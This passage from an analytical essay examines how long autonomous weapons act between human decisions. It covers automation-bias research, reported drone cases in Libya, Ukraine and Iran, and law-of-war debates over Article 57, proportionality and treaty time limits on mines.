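Training has some experimental support. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise the signals almost automatically, and found no decline during the watch. In other studies, people who had trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare. Trainers could therefore simulate many more faults than a real weapon produces, whereas the Patriot crews had mostly drilled routine launches. But a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with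 aids of varying accuracy. A crew trained on simulated faults may relax again after months with a weapon that works. Puscas adds that operators of systems that keep learning will need new kinds of training to keep their understanding of the machine up to date.

### Check-ins, and conditions agreed before launch

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or even eliminate the decline in performance. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a version of Mackworth's clock while responding to flashes of light. Interrupting them for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of their responses.

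A fast gun can complete several engagements during a 30-second interruption, so either a second person has to take over or the weapon has to pause. A check-in that only confirms operators are awake doesn't change the width of the decision cycle. But if the weapon must stop until someone has reviewed the situation and authorised it to continue, each check-in ends one cycle and starts another. This in effect sets a time limit, which only helps if the operator does more than approve by habit.

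The alternative is to rely less on watching and more on conditions agreed before launch, such as Devitt's advance control directives. She mainly argues that people cannot speed up careful reasoning to match a machine, so they have to do it beforehand. She says the proposal still needs legal work, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it.

Devitt describes a partial precedent in the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel. It crosses the ocean by itself, and a remote operator takes over when it has to avoid a collision. This arrangement works only if someone or something recognises when to hand over, and it is easier to recognise that a ship is on a collision course than that a weapon has matched the wrong target.

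The experiments on attention support advance conditions only indirectly, by showing how unreliable human supervision is. A munition programmed to stop searching after an hour will stop whether or not anyone is paying attention. But the people who draft the conditions can also suffer from automation bias, especially if they learn about the weapon mainly from a simulation that leaves out its worst errors. Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by running the same simulated missions under conditions that officers set in advance and under a supervisor with a stop button, then counting the mistaken strikes.

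## What is known from Libya, Ukraine and Iran

The supervisors in these experiments always had a working connection to the machine. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the connection, and drone makers on both sides have responded by letting software finish the attack. A few reports describe weapons that chose their own targets in combat in Libya, Ukraine and Iran. Most trace back to one source each, and few give the time or distance over which the weapon acted without human intervention.

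### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report comes from a single paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, a group of independent investigators, reprinted in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In March 2021 the Panel described an offensive that the government in Tripoli had announced a year earlier against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. The Panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. According to the Panel, users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data connection to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

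The passage leaves open whether an autonomous weapon attacked anyone, since, given the word "or", remotely piloted drones could have carried out all of the attacks. The sentence about data connections describes how users had set up the weapons rather than a particular strike. The passage also omits the flight time, the search area, the number of attacks and what the operators chose before launch.

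It is also uncertain whether the weapons killed anyone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed people. News Sniffer's *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, an archived New York Times article, says that the Panel reported no casualties or injuries and that the United Nations declined to comment. According to Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), the Panel implied that soldiers probably died. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, though it was unclear who had deployed it. The remnants are good evidence that the munition was there, but not of how anyone used it.

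### How jamming moves decisions to the machine

Pilots steer many of the small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. While the link works, the pilot can change course or call off the attack until the last moment, so the drone spends almost no time outside human control. When jamming cuts the link, the attack fails unless onboard software can take over some of the pilot's work.

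Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times report, describes an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-occupied village on Ukraine's border. A surveillance drone had spotted a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. A Ukrainian pilot sent two ordinary drones against them, but jamming stopped both. A second pilot then flew a Bumblebee, made by a company run by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot selected the target and pressed a button to hand over control. The Ukrainian crew lost contact with the Bumblebee during the approach, but it kept correcting its course and speed and hit the target, as another drone's camera showed. It is unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

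A person had chosen that target, but once contact failed, the crew could no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian had walked up to the warehouse.

Digi24 doesn't say how far the Bumblebee flew on its own. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the onboard computer of the Lupynis, a Ukrainian drone, takes over for the last 500 metres. In a test that NPR's reporters watched, the pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, the drone would cover 500 metres in 18 seconds.

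A lock only helps if the pilot can see the target before the link fails. If jamming starts 10 km from the target, a drone flying at the same speed still has six minutes to go, and the pilot has seen nothing to lock on to. The pilot could enter coordinates before launch, but jammers also block satellite navigation, so the drone would have to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. This is enough to reach a fixed target such as a warehouse, but if the target is a truck that has moved since it was last seen, the drone will need permission to look for a truck. Longer-range jamming therefore leaves more of the decision cycle to the machine, which has to take over before a person can identify the target.

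A drone that resists jamming is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a person may still choose what it attacks (Outlook India, 2026). CNN's *Ukraine’s AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia’s energy industry* located one Ukrainian drone strike at a refinery in Ryazan, more than 500 km from Ukraine. A source quoted in Nordot's copy of the report said that planners set the routes in advance and that an onboard computer with terrain data keeps the drones accurate under jamming. These drones fly long distances without help to targets that people chose before launch.

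Jamming is one reason for giving machines more to do. Another is that pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot exposes fewer people. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that enemy systems could decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. That would be a strong argument if his drone had to react within microseconds, but in the test the pilot had time to find the car, check the monitor and lock on.

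### Holding a lock and choosing a target

Once a drone is locked onto a target, its software looks for that one marked object in each new camera image and steers towards it. A drone that selects its own target uses software to compare whatever comes into view with a target profile, such as the general appearance of a tank. A locked drone can follow the wrong car because the lock shifts to a similar one nearby or because the pilot marked the wrong one to begin with. A drone that selects its own target can misidentify any object it passes, including ones its user didn't know were there.

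Descriptions of these weapons often blur the difference between automating most of an interception and automating the decision to use force. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* (2026) reports on a drone that hunts the Shahed attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that the technology automated 95% of the interception. But the operator selects the Shahed and orders the strike before the interceptor guides itself and locks on. The remaining 5% includes the decision to use force, so each human decision still authorises only one engagement.

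It is harder to tell whether a person or the software chose the targets in a Ukrainian attack on Russian aircraft. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, Ukraine said the drones used AI "to find and strike their targets" when they lost their signal. "Find" could mean that the software located an aircraft someone had already marked, or that it picked any suitable aircraft. The same ambiguity can arise within one flight. If smoke hides a marked truck for three seconds and the software then attacks the next truck that looks similar, it has in effect chosen a target, although the pilot authorised only a lock on the first truck.

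The size of the "target" matters as well. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes upgrades to the Russian Lancet that reportedly let it hit vulnerable points on a vehicle. If an operator selects a tank and the software selects a spot on its armour, most people would say the operator chose the target. It is less clear who chose the target when the operator selects a petrol station and the software selects something in it.

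### Drones that look for their own targets

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) reported a test two years earlier in which Ukrainian drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. People chose the area and switched on what the developer called "Terminator mode", and software selected the targets. If each drone carried one warhead, a single human decision allowed up to ten engagements.

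The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He told the source cited by Tom's Hardware (2026) that the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". Without video, nobody could have watched the drones choose their targets. A reconnaissance aircraft might find bodies afterwards, but on a heavily contested part of the front it would be hard to tell which weapon had killed them.

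CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no communication parts through which an operator could have controlled the drones. The paper also reports that V2Us have selected targets independently and flown in groups, using visual markings to coordinate. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on electronic warfare, said in an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026) that Russia had used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

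Beskrestnov said that an operator can send such a drone in a chosen direction and order it to attack the first warehouse it detects. The order specifies a direction and a target profile, but not a particular building. Unless a perimeter is programmed, the drone searches until it finds a warehouse or its battery runs out. A commander could assess the warehouses along the route beforehand, but would need to know which one the drone would recognise first.

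These reports mark a change since March 2025, when the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Near the station, its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others.

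Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, and that none was transmitting radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio, though a drone programmed only with coordinates would not need an antenna either.

Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Bondar told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module alone is weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets, because several types of Russian weapon contain the same kind of module, and it can also keep a drone on course by comparing terrain images. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried such images.

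The strongest evidence is the software in the drone's module, which Ukrainian officials said was not encrypted. They said the code showed what the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the drone could choose an object at the station, but outsiders haven't been able to check this. New York Times reporters photographed modules in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but the article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account, according to Outlook India. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and most other coverage retell the same New York Times investigation, so they add little independent support.

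The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. CSIS gives the first version a range of 30 to 40 km and the second up to 80 km. At an assumed 100 km/h, the first could fly for at most 24 minutes and the second for 48. Nobody could have intervened by radio during the flight. The software searched for an object to hit around one petrol station, probably for a much shorter time, perhaps seconds. The drone carried one warhead, so it could attack only once.

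This cycle is narrow compared with that of a Harpy, which searches for hours, but it did not protect the three people who died. Limits on time and area don't help much when the people who launch a weapon send it where civilians are likely to be. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its experimental drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Even if the drone had correctly matched its target profile and hit a propane tank, people buying petrol could still have died.

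It is also unclear whether autonomous targeting caused the deaths. The drone crashed before it reached the station, and it may have failed to navigate around a building rather than chosen the wrong target. A pilot might have avoided the wall and killed more people at the tanks, so the case can't establish that software chooses targets worse than a person would. But shortening the search from, say, twenty seconds to five would have made no difference to people standing between the drone and the station.

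Bondar said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The CSIS paper had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" may mean injuries, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

### US attacks on Iran

There is much less evidence from Iran. In November 2026 AFP reported that, according to unnamed analysts, Russia had deployed autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the US had also used them in attacks in Iran. The report doesn't identify the weapon used in Iran, the date, the target or what the operator decided. "Autonomous weapon" could mean a munition that searched for a radar or a drone that held a lock on a building, and these would have very different decision cycles. The claim may well be true, but it cannot be used to estimate how long any weapon acted alone.

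The same report quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who said US forces had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. He was discussing AI that helps generate targets, which is a different use of the technology. Small Wars Journal likewise describes the AI used in the Iran war as a targeting aid, and says a person still makes the final decision to engage under current US concepts.

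A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each one depends on how many officers share the work. If 50 officers each worked 12 hours, they would have 20 targets apiece and an average of 36 minutes for each. Five officers working the same hours would average under four minutes. The daily total alone therefore doesn't show whether officers judged the suggestions carefully or approved them by habit. In either case, if each approval covers one strike, there is one engagement per human decision.

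Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that these support systems carry many unacceptable risks and are already in wide use. She may be right that they deserve more attention than autonomous weapons. But a time limit on an autonomous weapon would not stop a targeting officer from approving every suggestion a support system makes. Counting the 1,000 targets as autonomous attacks would also make weapons that select their own targets look far more common than the evidence supports.

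### Wreckage, makers' claims and official statements

Wreckage is most useful for ruling out possibilities. If a drone had no radio and no cable, no one was piloting it at the end of its flight. To establish what its software was allowed to choose, investigators need the code and the mission settings, which an explosion may destroy. The most informative wreckage therefore comes from drones that failed to explode, but these may have had different settings from those that did. The name of the aircraft doesn't show how it was controlled either, because versions differ. CSIS describes a reconnaissance version of the Molniya that reportedly sends data through Starlink satellites, while the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas.

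Manufacturers know what their software can do, but they also have a commercial interest in how it is perceived. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, said it had hit fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked more like human steering than the work of an onboard algorithm. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted cooperating swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no publicly verifiable evidence that anyone had used them in combat. By contrast, one of the Lupynis's developers told NPR that humans select the target, though Azhnyuk himself said that similar software can be used "to choose a target autonomously".

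Official statements are hard to use for similar reasons. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russia's use of such weapons and keeping quiet about its own. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially has no systems in service that can select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. The reported prohibition is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's announcement about the interceptor, which locks on by itself in that stage. Meduza reports that Fedorov, after leaving office, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Because these were tests, the official claim that no such systems are in service could still be accurate. Fedorov's statement is fairly credible because it doesn't support Ukraine's accusations against Russia.

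Some official claims include almost no detail that can be checked. TechSpot reports a LinkedIn post in which a Ukrainian general said that Russia's MS001 drone could see, analyse, decide and strike without external commands. He also said it sends back live data. If so, its users may be able to watch it work, and perhaps intervene, but it is unclear from the claim whether they do.

To settle one of these cases, an investigator would need the drone's software and the order under which it flew. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation harder to prove and easier to deny. A log stored on the drone would usually be destroyed with it. The launch crew could record the area, time limit and target profile before take-off. That record would survive the attack, but an army might not release it.

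### Short flights and unknown search areas

The reported cases only partly fit the idea that autonomous attacks are narrow. The table shows what the sources report about each case. The estimates for the Lupynis and the Molniya are based on an assumed speed of 100 km/h.

| Case | What people chose | What software did | Time or distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya | Not reported | May have selected targets | Not reported |
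| Lupynis | The target | Held the lock and steered | Last 500 m, or about 18 seconds |
| Bumblebee near Borysivka | The target | Held the lock and steered | Part of the final approach |
| Chasiv Yar test | An area | Reportedly selected soldiers | Not reported |
| V2U | Direction and type of target, in Beskrestnov's example | Probably selected the target | Not reported |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | The petrol station | Probably selected an object there | At most 24 or 48 minutes, depending on the version |
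| US attacks in Iran | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Only two cases are clearly narrow, and in both a person had already chosen the target. For the cases where software probably chose the target, the sources give no search time, and they give a definite location only for Zaporizhzhia. The Lupynis's 500 metres does not show that drones which choose their own targets also act alone for only a few seconds.

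The drones in these cases seem to have short cycles mainly because they are small and carry one warhead. Fitting a larger battery removes a limit set by the old one, and the Molniya's range has already doubled between versions. Beskrestnov expects Russia's Shaheds to start identifying targets with neural networks too, and thinks jamming across Russia will push Ukraine towards a similar solution for its own long-range drones. At an assumed 185 km/h, a drone would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes to fly 500 km.

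A drone might search for targets during only part of a long flight. If it is allowed to look for a target only inside a refinery's fence, it spends most of the flight navigating, and people along the route are at less risk. If it is programmed to attack the first fuel tank it recognises, it could start searching soon after launch and search every town on the way.

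## What the law of war requires between one human decision and the next

No general rule in the law of war limits how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. States have agreed on time limits for certain mines, but not for a drone that searches every town on its way to a fuel depot. The legal argument for such limits therefore starts from duties that apply to every attack. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and the longer and more widely a weapon searches, the less the judgement they made when activating it covers what it later hits.

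### Judging an attack and stopping it

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in most detail. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but in *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher consider most of the Protocol's rules on attacks to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Both were professors at the US Naval War College and wrote in a personal capacity.

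Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must minimise civilian harm, including through their choice of weapons and methods. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues once the attack has begun.

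What the law requires depends largely on what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An artillery crew breaks no rule by being unable to call back a shell. The shell lands within a minute or two, so the crew is unlikely to learn anything new before then. During a nine-hour search, however, a commander may well learn that refugees have camped beside a target. If the munition has no radio link, the commander can do nothing about it, and the legal question is then whether the commander should have used a different weapon.

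The ICRC argues that an attacker who chooses an autonomous weapon is not excused from taking precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the commander could feasibly have used a munition with a radio link, Article 57 may have required it. Schmitt and Thurnher accept the principle but stress that an attacker has to choose the weapon that is safer for civilians only if doing so neither makes the mission less likely to succeed nor puts the operator at significant risk. Where the enemy jams every radio link, a munition that relies on one may not be a real alternative.

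According to the ICRC, instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel the attack continues after they are issued. A timer that switches the weapon off is not sufficient either. This counts against relying only on advance control directives like those Devitt proposes, however carefully officers draft them.

### What counts as one attack

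All these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition sets no limit on duration, area or number of targets. This matters far more for a weapon that can strike 20 times in a day than for a rifle shot, because if the whole day counts as one attack, a commander might claim to have judged all 20 strikes in a single decision.

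The ICRC rejects that reading. It counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, and it treats each attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. It argues that people must make the legal assessment and can do so only before activation, because the weapon afterwards selects targets without them. It cites the rules on landmines, several of which apply the law on attacks when someone lays the mine, not when it explodes.

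On this reading, 20 strikes are 20 attacks that all began when the user activated the weapon. This is why the user must judge every possible strike at that point, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The duty to cancel also applies throughout the search, because the attacks are already under way.

The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. It also assumes that a person may lawfully judge a strike hours before it happens. Someone could agree that people must make the assessment but reject that assumption, and conclude that a strike is unlawful if nobody can assess it when it happens.

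*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for the Geneva talks in 2016, argues that each attack needs a human decision, so a weapon may not move on to another attack unless a person orders it to. In their view, the order must come at the tactical level, where commanders deal with particular engagements, so a general's plan for a campaign would not be enough. Moyes runs Article 36, an organisation that has campaigned for human control over individual attacks.

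Roff and Moyes worry that as weapons become able to strike more targets over larger areas, armed forces may start to describe whole operations as single attacks. Commanders would then know less and less about each target while still formally complying with the law. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, but they leave open how close together the objects must be and how long the attack may last, which they say is to some extent unsettled.

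The two positions can give different answers about a drone with four missiles. The ICRC defines an attack narrowly but lets one decision cover many attacks, so under its reading the drone may fire all four missiles without a new order if its user was able to judge every possible strike at activation. Roff and Moyes would require a new order for each separate attack, but they cannot say how large a single attack is.

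The rule on proportionality offers some help in deciding how large a single attack can be. Ten states, including Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that commanders should assess military advantage from the attack "as a whole" and not from isolated parts of it. The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that strikes count as one attack only if they are related, for example because they all serve to destroy one composite target. Loitering munitions sent against the radars of a single air-defence system could meet this test. The commander could then count each strike's contribution to disabling the system, but would still have to weigh each strike against the civilian harm it might cause.

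Common purpose is a sensible test of whether strikes count as one attack, but a lenient one if nothing else limits the attack. A commander could call every radar in a country part of one air-defence system and let munitions search for and strike them for a month. The Protocol has a stricter rule for places where civilians live, which prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as one. A munition that hits each radar precisely does not do this, so the rule doesn't settle whether the strikes are one attack or several. But it suggests that commanders have less freedom to group targets where civilians live between them.

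### A radar in the desert

An invented case shows how much the surroundings matter. A commander wants to clear a route for aircraft. Reconnaissance has found two mobile military radars in 3,600 km² of desert with no roads or settlements. A crew programs a munition with a perimeter around the desert and a target profile containing the signals of the two radar types, then launches it at three in the morning. The munition has one warhead, nine hours of fuel and no radio link.

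The commander can probably satisfy all three rules. The ICRC classes military radars as military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change during the search. Destroying one must still bring a definite military advantage at the time of the strike. It normally would throughout the nine hours, but a ceasefire in the fifth hour could remove that advantage. There are no civilians, so the expected civilian harm is close to zero regardless of which radar the munition hits and when. The reconnaissance flight counts as a precaution if it was recent enough.

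Schmitt and Thurnher would allow a much cruder weapon. They argue that even a weapon that cannot distinguish military objects from civilian ones is lawful where there are no civilians, such as in an attack on tanks in a remote desert. They compare it to Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles, which Iraq could have used lawfully against troops in open desert but not against cities. But they add that users must be able to confine such a weapon to an area, and arguably to a period, because few places are always free of civilians. The limit on area is significant because it comes from an article that defends autonomous weapons against a ban.

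### The same munition over a town

Now suppose the perimeter also includes a town. Before the launch, a crew drives one of the radars into the town and parks it beside the market square. The munition detects the radar's signal and matches it correctly. The radar is still a military target, so attacking it would satisfy the rule of distinction, but the strike could harm the people around it.

Suppose that a strike would kill two civilians before the market opens at nine, and 40 between nine and noon. If the munition is equally likely to strike at any point in its nine-hour search, the average is about 15 deaths. The law sets no number for what is excessive, but suppose the commander reasonably judges that up to 20 deaths would not be excessive for destroying the radar, and that 40 would be. A commander who treated the whole search as one attack might launch because the average is below 20.

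The ICRC's reading does not allow this, because every possible strike must comply and a strike after nine would not. The launch is lawful only if the munition stops searching by nine. In this example, the existing proportionality rule therefore imposes a six-hour limit.

An attacker can sometimes rely on an average, because the test is what the attacker could expect beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five deaths from a strike that unpredictably causes 15. If five deaths were not excessive, the attacker has not broken the rule. But a market's opening hours are predictable, so a pilot who bombed the square during those hours could not defend the raid by saying that it could equally have taken place at dawn.

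More often, a commander won't know where in the town a radar will be. There could be two people around it or 200, so the commander has no sound way to judge the strike in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that designers could program a weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. That might work for a weapon that can detect people, but a munition that detects only radar signals cannot count them, so the only remaining safeguard is a perimeter that excludes the town.

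The commander also has to know what else could trigger the munition. If its target profile were broad enough to match the radar of a civilian airport, using it could also violate the rule of distinction. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if someone activates a weapon without knowing whether anything other than the intended military objects could trigger it.

A drone with several missiles again raises the question of what counts as a single attack. Suppose it destroys the first radar in the desert at four and reaches the second in the town at ten. Roff and Moyes would presumably see two attacks and require a new order before the second. The ICRC would also see two attacks, but would accept the original decision if it had properly covered the strike in the town. The decision could not have covered that strike, because the crowd around the radar was unknown. Under both positions, then,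 the drone should not fire in the town. They would differ only if the second radar were also in the desert.

### Making the decision before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher offer the most developed argument that existing law is enough. They accept that software cannot weigh military advantage against civilian lives, and don't expect that to change soon. In their view it doesn't need to, because people make these judgements earlier, first when they program the weapon and then when a commander orders it into battle, which they call the "decisive juncture". The software only checks measurable conditions, and stops the attack or requests guidance if those conditions aren't met.

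The legal test would then be whether the commander acted reasonably. That would depend on how many features of the place the weapon could evaluate and how accurately, whether the area was stable or changing, and whether the programmed limits suited the area. Schmitt and Thurnher object to holding machines to a higher standard than people, who also make mistakes. They point to the two US Army helicopters that American fighter pilots shot down over northern Iraq in 1994, after passing close enough to look at them. They also argue that a ban could cause civilian deaths if it forced an attacker to use a cruder weapon instead of a more discriminating autonomous one.

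Schmitt and Thurnher's position on time is closer to the ICRC's than this summary suggests. They call time a "particularly critical issue". A human operator can sometimes revise a judgement until the moment of impact, but most autonomous weapons keep the settings they had when a person could last change them. They write that the longer ago that was, the greater the risk of a result the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use the weapon generally becomes. For example, a commander may have relied on a study of when people use a particular road, and their habits may have changed since.

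Both sides accept that width affects whether a launch is lawful. They disagree about how strictly to apply the test of reasonableness, and about whether armed forces will apply it well without agreed limits. The test can fit both an empty seabed and a crowded market, which a fixed number of hours could not. But it sets no time when a crew must end the search, and two careful commanders could choose limits that differ by hours. Investigators would usually apply the test after learning what the weapon had hit, and they would often belong to the same armed forces as the commander. The ICRC believes that the main limits it proposes already follow from existing law, but it wants states to write them down because states disagree about what the law requires.

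Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapons had left the drawing board, although the Harpy was already in service. This means they expected legal reviews and commanders' good sense to restrain weapons that they thought nobody had yet used, but it doesn't undermine their reading of the law.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two Dutch government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee on international law, held that meaningful human control is always essential and that people exercise much of it before they deploy the weapon. This idea became known as control in the "wider loop", which includes planning as well as the final engagement.

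In its reply to the advice, the Dutch government quoted the councils' working definition of an autonomous weapon. This definition is narrower than the ICRC's because it covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop once people have decided to use them. The government argued that people still control such a weapon because they choose the target and the weapon, plan the mission and estimate the civilian harm beforehand. They also set the conditions within which the weapon acts and assess the effects afterwards, it said.

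This describes fairly well how armed forces plan strikes on known targets. Planning staff also have more time and information than an operator with ten seconds to press a button, and the experiments on human supervision give good reason to prefer the planners' judgement. But it leaves little room for the duty to cancel an attack, since the definition rules out intervention.

Dutch politicians disagreed about this too. The green party GroenLinks wanted the government to insist on at least "on the loop" control, under which someone can still stop the weapon. The government replied that autonomous weapons were under meaningful human control if people used them responsibly, but it rejected "fully autonomous" weapons in advance. At the government's request, the councils later updated the advice in their 2015 report in the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021).

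Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize the wider loop in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They accept it, within limits, for planned attacks on targets whose existence and location are known in advance. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during a mission, the kind a loitering munition looks for. The state owes the people of a town constant care, but after launch it has nobody who can act on that duty. Their *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* quotes a similar complaint from the ICRC, which said in 2019 that the wider loop did not adequately capture the human control the law requires.

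Amoroso and Tamburrini go a little too far in calling the weapon's autonomy after launch "unrestrained". A munition that may search only the desert, and only until nine o'clock, is restrained even if nobody is watching it. The better criticism is that the wider loop doesn't require any such limits. The same careful planning could approve a one-hour search of the desert or a nine-hour search of the town, and the planners could claim to have exercised control in both cases.

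### Control that depends on the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini also object to a single strict rule for all weapons, because it would prohibit guns such as the Phalanx, which few people consider unlawful when they fire at incoming missiles. They propose matching the degree of control to what the weapon is for, where people use it and how it works. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

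1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, each written as a rule with conditions. For example, level 4 might be enough for a weapon that defends only against missiles and shells. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a known target, because someone only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control, because it makes a weapon harder to predict.

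Level 5 would generally be unacceptable, and a programmed boundary alone would not change this. But Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception if the limits on space and time are so strict that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. They consider several missiles fired together at one particular line of tanks to be under full human control, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A Brimstone missile that searches a set area for tanks is a borderline case, but they would not exempt it because nobody has chosen which tank it hits.

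They support this with the missile's history. An earlier Brimstone could work only by itself, which was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently had the missile modified so that an operator could pick the target with a laser. This is good evidence that the British military found area searches too risky in that war. It is weaker evidence about the law because, as Schmitt and Thurnher point out, armed forces often adopt rules of engagement stricter than the law requires.

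The proposal would probably prohibit the launch over the desert as well as the one over the town, unless states agreed on an exception, because a nine-hour search of 3,600 km² is hardly severely limited. Prohibiting the desert launch would be a real military loss, since radar-hunting munitions are useful for their ability to wait and jamming may make levels 1 to 4 impossible. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that militaries should then use something else. But they are arguing about what states ought to agree, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher describe what they believe the law already permits. The desert launch looks defensible under existing law.

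### Treaties that already set time limits

States have regulated mines, the simplest autonomous weapons, for over a century, and some of the rules include numbers.

The oldest rule is in Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which covers contact mines at sea. It forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless these become harmless within one hour after the layer loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The convention also forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target.

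The hour begins when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. A comparable rule for a loitering munition would let it search for as long as an operator could stop it, and for one more hour if the link failed. If the munition had no link, the hour would begin at launch, so a nine-hour search would exceed the limit by eight hours.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets more detailed standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

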